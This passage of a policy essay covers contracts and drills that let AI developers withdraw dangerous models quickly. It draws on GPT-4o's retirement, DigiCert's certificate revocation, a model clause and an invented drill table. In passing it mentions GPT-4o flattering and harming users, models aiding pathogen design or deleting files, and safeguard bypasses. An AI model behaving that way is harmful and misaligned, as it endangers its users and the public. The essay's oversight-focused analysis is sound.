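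OpenAI gave businesses longer. According to its support article *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, customers on Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could keep using GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement. Developers had 91 days' notice, from 18 November 2025 to 17 February 2026, before OpenAI shut down `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the API alias for the version used in ChatGPT. Individual subscribers, the people most likely to be emotionally attached to GPT-4o, therefore had the least time to prepare.

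Two weeks was arguably less than the "plenty of notice" Altman had promised, and much less than API customers usually get. Some users saw the date, the day before Valentine's Day, as a cruel joke. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and viewers of a live podcast with Altman sent thousands of messages about GPT-4o. Posts using #keep4o peaked around the retirement, then gradually fell. OpenAI did not bring the model back to the app.

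Some users tried to recreate ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o through the API, where other snapshots of the model remained available. They could get an exact copy only until the API alias for that version was shut down. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a fixed snapshot of the later ChatGPT version, so the newest one left dated from November 2024. The API still helped people who missed the model, but OpenAI would have had to remove GPT-4o there too if it had wanted to stop the model from causing harm.

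People who followed OpenAI's advice soon had to move again. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o, though it had named GPT-5.1 as one of two models with GPT-4o's best qualities. Frequent changes may discourage people from getting so attached to one model, but they also make it harder to believe a promise that the next model will preserve what users valued.

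OpenAI's legal trouble continued after it retired GPT-4o. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. These suits concern much more than GPT-4o. But withdrawing a model does not cancel claims about what it did while in use, so the threat of lawsuits gives a developer more reason to act early than late.

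### Whether protest could reverse a safety withdrawal

The August episode could mean that users can force a developer to restore a dangerous model. OpenAI agreed within about a day to restore GPT-4o, although it had publicly admitted the model's failings the week before. In October 2025, Altman said the model "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but promised that paying adults could keep it for the time being. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for six months after its return.

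It could also mean only that users can reverse a product decision that a company makes without warning or a good explanation. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as a better and simpler product, and had not said that it was removing GPT-4o to protect anyone. Users who thought GPT-5 was worse had good reason to ask for the old model back, and OpenAI could agree without appearing to abandon a safety decision. In February the campaign was busier, but OpenAI had given a warning and an explanation, and it did not reverse its decision.

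This narrower account fits the evidence better, but notice and explanation may have been only partly responsible. By February most people had switched to newer models, which OpenAI had adjusted to suit users who liked GPT-4o. The lawsuits had also made it riskier to keep GPT-4o, and lawyers for the plaintiffs claimed that they had pushed OpenAI to act. Two removals are too few to show which of these factors mattered most.

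Replika's experience suggests that a safety reason may not be enough to keep a restriction in place. The company was responding to a regulator's concern about children, and later partly reversed the change. However, it had applied the change to adults outside Italy, whom the order did not cover, and users were reportedly unsure why the company had made it. They might have accepted a restriction that was clearly explained and better matched to the danger.

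An emergency withdrawal would resemble the August removal more than the February one, because the developer could not give two weeks' warning. Naito recommends gradual changes and a short period in which the old and new models are both available. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Only some of these ideas would work in an emergency. The developer could preserve people's conversations, offer a safe model with a familiar style and provide human support, but it could not keep the dangerous model available, even to the users most attached to it.

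The developer could also explain the danger on the first day. OpenAI has not tried this with GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether attached users would have believed the explanation. They would probably find it easier to accept that a model could help someone make a pathogen than that their own conversations were bad for them. A developer that withdraws a model because of pathogen risk is protecting outsiders, and most of the public would probably support it. When the danger is to the users themselves, many of the users it is trying to protect will insist that the model helps them, and some may be right.

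Naito argues that users' attachment to a model shortens the period in which its developer can easily change it. O'Brien and colleagues feared a similar effect when other firms' software depends on a model. OpenAI removed the flattering update after a few days with little resistance, but GPT-4o had been the default for 15 months when OpenAI first tried to remove it. A developer that suspects a model of harming its users therefore has a reason to restrict it early, even if the evidence is incomplete.

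## Writing and rehearsing a right to emergency withdrawal

To withdraw a model before the evidence is complete, a developer needs a contract right that does not require proof of harm, and staff who have practised using it. A company that sells website certificates had such a right in 2024 and still missed its deadline.

DigiCert's certificates let browsers check that a website is genuine. In July 2024 the company found that it had issued many of them after a faulty check that omitted an underscore. Industry rules gave it 24 hours to revoke them, and its published customer agreement allowed it to do so "without notice". According to the public incident report *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), the company took five days to revoke all 83,267 affected certificates.

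About 20 hours after DigiCert warned its customers, one of them, Alegeus, won a temporary restraining order, a short-term court order barring DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a presentation to the body that writes the industry's rules, summarises Alegeus's arguments that revocation would cut people off from healthcare accounts, that a week's delay would do little harm, and that the error was DigiCert's own. The court had not seen all the contract documents. Within an hour of the order, DigiCert gave every customer up to five days, partly because others had warned of harm to critical infrastructure.

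A developer withdrawing a model that helps people make pathogens would have a much better argument about the public interest. It could still lose an urgent hearing if only the customer's lawyers were ready, so it should have the contract and a sworn statement of the danger prepared. It should also cut access before announcing the withdrawal, because courts are usually more willing to keep a service running than to order a company to restart one. A commenter on Rowley's report argued that DigiCert would have avoided the whole affair by revoking first.

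### Choices in drafting the clause

The trigger could be the developer's reasonable belief, a threshold in its safety framework, or a finding by an outside body. A threshold is easier to prove, but frameworks cover only a few kinds of danger, and a model that deletes files during ordinary work might not cross any threshold. An outside finding would reassure customers who suspect the emergency is an excuse, but it could take days to arrive. Reasonable belief is the fastest trigger and the easiest to abuse. The developer can make it more credible by treating a crossed threshold or an outside finding as evidence for it. As a threshold that staff could recognise quickly, O'Brien and colleagues suggested evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen.

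They recommended a chain of command for decisions when senior people are unavailable. They also described the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. A developer could combine the two by letting the safety engineer on duty suspend a model for 24 hours and requiring an executive to approve anything longer. These roles belong in the internal plan, because if the contract named the decision-maker, a customer could argue that a withdrawal approved by someone else was invalid.

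The right should cover all customers, with any exemptions settled beforehand. DigiCert tried to identify exceptional cases during the emergency, and so many customers applied that its staff gave up and delayed withdrawal for almost everyone.

Withdrawal should not depend on a promised substitute, because the only safe model may be a weaker one. Terms.Law recommends a quality floor for substitutes, so that a provider cannot quietly replace a leading model with one two generations older. The floor is reasonable if it lets a customer who receives a poor substitute get a refund and end the contract, but unsafe if the provider must keep a dangerous model running until it has a substitute that meets the floor.

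Refunds make the right fairer and discourage its misuse, since a developer gains less from a false safety claim if it has to return the money. Liability for lost profits would discourage developers from using the right in a real emergency.

The developer also has to decide what would allow the model to return. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that when Fable 5 came back, Anthropic promised to tell the government about misuse, look for weaknesses in its own security and consult officials on later releases. The Commerce Department's AI lab tested the new filter. No government sets such conditions after a voluntary withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues listed a ban on redeployment until an independent review approves it. Outside testing is worth having, but requiring approval could keep a harmless model offline for months if the reviewer were slow.

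### A model clause

The wording below makes these choices. A lawyer would need to adapt it to local law and to the rest of the contract.

1. The Provider may suspend or permanently withdraw a Model if it reasonably believes that continued access creates a serious risk of death, injury, major damage or large-scale attacks on computer systems, and that no narrower step it can reasonably take in time would be enough. It does not matter who would cause or suffer the harm, or whether the Customer has done anything wrong.
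2. The Provider may also do so if a public authority orders it, or asks for it in writing on grounds of safety or national security. Saving money or freeing capacity is not a ground.
3. The Provider need not give notice beforehand. It will notify the Customer within four hours of ending access and explain the general reason within ten days. It may leave out details that could help someone cause harm.
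4. The Provider will offer any substitute it considers safe, at no higher price for 90 days. The Customer may refuse it.
5. Fees for the Model stop when access stops, and the Provider will refund capacity reserved for it. After 14 days without the Model, the Customer may end the affected order, recover its remaining prepaid fees and owe no unmet minimum spend.
6. A withdrawal under this clause is not a breach. Paragraph 5 contains the Customer's only remedies, unless the Provider acted in bad faith.
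7. The Provider will review the withdrawal every 30 days and restore the Model once it reasonably believes the risk is acceptable. After 180 days it will either restore the Model or retire it.
8. This clause overrides any promise of notice, availability, transition help or a particular version, including a promise in an order form.

### Four test cases

Suppose testers discover, six months after release, that a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Paragraph 1 covers this case clearly, but the current business terms of Anthropic and OpenAI do not. The developer can switch the model off while it finds out whether a filter would work, because the standard is what it can do in time. If the hospital supplier had paid $90,000 for three months of reserved capacity and used one month, it would get $60,000 back but would have to pay for testing a replacement itself.

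In the second case, a thief steals the supplier's login credentials and uses the model to write malicious software. Cancelling those credentials would stop the thief, so the clause does not justify withdrawing the model from everyone. The developer should use its ordinary right to suspend an account. If the thief had found a way to bypass the safeguards from any account, paragraph 1 would apply.

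A government order is the easiest case, and the clause adds least there. Mishcon de Reya notes that most agreements with AI providers already allow suspension for regulatory compliance. The clause adds the refund and lets the developer act on a written request before a formal order arrives. But officials could then get a model removed without using, or perhaps having, the legal power to demand it. Customers who worry about political pressure could fairly ask to limit paragraph 2 to binding orders.

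The last case is a withdrawal motivated by cost. A developer wants to use an old model's computers to run a new model, and cites a minor weakness in the old one that it has known about for months. Paragraph 2 rules this out, and the developer's records would probably show the real motive, especially if the developer had kept using the old model in its own products. The customer could then claim damages under the rest of the contract.

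A harder case is a model that would be safe if the developer spent $2 million a month on people to review suspicious requests. Paragraph 1 requires only steps the developer can "reasonably" take. An arbitrator would probably expect the developer to pay for the reviewers if the model earned $100 million a month, but not if it earned $1 million.

### What customers ask for in return

Lawyers and engineers who advise AI customers published a good deal of guidance in 2026, much of it about staying on one model for longer. The most detailed is *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues, 2026), a set of template contract terms for companies buying AI. Pan gives an engineer's checklist in *The LLM Contract Clauses That Actually Matter* and warns that vendors will almost never promise to serve a model indefinitely. The law firm Morgan Lewis covers the end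 of a contract in *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals* and *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*.

| Customer's demand | Recommended by | Can it coexist with an emergency right? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months' notice of retirement, written into the contract | Pan | Yes, for ordinary retirements |
| A fixed version for 12 months, then 90 days' notice | Bridge and colleagues | Only if the emergency clause overrides it |
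| A right to reject a harmful change and stay on the old version | Bridge and colleagues | Not if the old version is the dangerous one |
| 90 days of help with moving to another provider | Bridge and colleagues | Yes, if the help does not require the withdrawn model |
| Continued access while the contract winds down | Morgan Lewis | Only to other models |
| Export of prompts, test sets and logs | Morgan Lewis | Yes |
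| A right to leave after a safety failure | National Law Review | Yes |

The demands that conflict with a right to emergency withdrawal all guarantee access to one model, whatever happens. Demands that help a customer leave make withdrawal easier, because a customer who can switch quickly loses less and has less reason to sue. The supplier should therefore press hardest for its prompts, its test letters and the records of how well each model drafted those letters.

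Bridge and colleagues include no safety exception in their fixed-version clause. But their terms, like OpenAI's agreement, have a procedure for copyright problems that ends in a refund if the provider cannot fix the problem. A developer could propose much the same steps for a dangerous model.

Two of their other terms could cause less obvious trouble. One caps the share of permitted requests that the model may refuse. A developer that tightened a filter to avoid a withdrawal would probably block some harmless requests too and might exceed the cap, so the cap needs an exception for urgent safety measures. The other requires the provider to tell customers about suspected attacks on the model within 24 hours. The developer could then have to reveal a bypass before fixing it, unless it cut access first or the contract let it withhold the details.

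### Passing the right to cloud companies and resellers

The clause binds the developer's own customers. If a cloud company runs its own copy of the model, its contract needs a matching duty, such as "Within 60 minutes of a verified request, the Distributor will stop serving the Model in every region and through every route. It may dispute the request only after complying."

Each side should name a contact who is on duty day and night, and a deputy. The two sides also need a way to verify requests, because an impostor who could order a withdrawal could shut down thousands of businesses. Some DigiCert customers mistook its genuine warning for a fraudulent email. The recipient could verify a request in a few minutes by calling back on a number the two companies have already exchanged.

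The cloud company should confirm when each region stopped serving the model, lock its copy of the weights, and delete that copy if the developer retires the model. In return, the developer could cover the refunds the cloud company owes its customers and accept responsibility if the alarm proves false. Without terms like these, the cloud company would be agreeing to lose sales whenever the developer judged an emergency withdrawal necessary.

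Resellers that only forward requests need prompt notice and customer terms that match the developer's, but not a switch of their own. They should also have to identify any company they resell to and get permission before storing a copy of the model. On an isolated military network, the developer can secure only a contact who has the authority to act on its warning.

### Rehearsing the withdrawal

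A year after DigiCert's difficulties, the certificate industry made rehearsals compulsory. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) requires every issuer to keep a plan for mass revocation and test it every year. The plan must include criteria for starting it, defined roles and a way to reach customers. Amazon and Microsoft, which both host other developers' AI models, voted for the rule.

*Mass Revocation Plans*, an unofficial copy of the text, says issuers may keep their plans private but must show them to auditors. Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices* adds that outside assessors must check that the plan is well documented, that tests show it can work, and that the issuer learns from the tests. Auditors of AI developers, such as those Illinois will require from 2028, could usefully make the same checks.

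The developer should start by listing every place the model runs. For each copy of the weights, it should record the region, the network address, the model's names and aliases, any fine-tuned versions, the share of traffic and the person to call. After the June suspension, Greenberg Traurig similarly advised customers to check aliases, routing and fallback behaviour.

The next step is a timed drill. *Mass Revocation Incident Preparation and Testing Plan*, a template for certificate issuers, accepts simulations and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an emergency. In *MRSP 3.0*, Wilson (2024) discussed a stricter draft rule for Mozilla that would have required issuers to revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days. A live test is better for models as well, because a discussion will not reveal a distribution channel that nobody remembers. The developer could place a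 harmless test model on every channel and withdraw it without warning. It could also time each ordinary retirement, although that would not test how quickly people decide to withdraw a model.

Timing should start when someone raises the alarm, not when an executive approves the withdrawal. A simple measure is the share of traffic that stops within one hour. In this invented example, a model answers a million requests an hour through three channels, and the cloud company is late in withdrawing it from two of its regions.

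| Channel | Requests per hour | Time from alarm to stop | Requests answered after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own platforms | 600,000 | 25 minutes | 250,000 |
| Cloud company, 18 regions | 270,000 | 50 minutes | 225,000 |
| Cloud company, two other regions | 30,000 | 2 hours 20 minutes | 70,000 |
| Private deployments | 100,000 | 5 hours | 500,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 1,045,000 |

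The developer stops 87% of traffic within an hour, but the private deployments, which carry a tenth of the traffic, account for almost half the requests answered after the alarm. Stopping these deployments within an hour would keep the model from answering 400,000 requests, more than the developer could prevent by switching off its own platforms instantly. The developer should therefore report both the share of traffic stopped within an hour and the number of requests answered after the alarm. An auditor should ask for the log behind these figures, choose a few routes at random, and send each a test request to confirm that the model is no longer available.

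Customers also need to rehearse losing a model. National Law Review recommends testing plans for AI incidents, but its examples, such as data breaches and harmful outputs, do not include this. Mishcon de Reya told firms to consider what would happen if a model disappeared at 48 hours' notice or less, and under the clause above they might get no notice at all.

### How plans fail

An inventory can omit a reseller that has its own copy of the model, perhaps because a sales team arranged a trial without telling the engineers. The developer can look for such copies by checking the inventory against contracts, invoices and records of where it has sent the weights.

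The fallback may share the flaw, so the developer should try the same attack on it before recommending it. O'Brien and colleagues advised withdrawing earlier versions as well if it is unclear whether they are safe. For some customers, the only dependable fallback is another company's model or no AI at all. At the hospital, working without AI means that clinicians write the letters themselves.

A safe fallback model can still run out of capacity. If it can handle 300,000 extra requests an hour and receives a million, 700,000 an hour will fail until engineers load the fallback onto the computers that the withdrawn model was using. The drill should measure how long that takes, and the plan should specify which customers get access first.

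Finally, the person who has to approve the withdrawal may be asleep or on a plane. Naming a deputy helps only if the deputy is willing to act, so some drills should begin at night with the chief executive unreachable, to test whether the deputy switches the model off or waits until morning.
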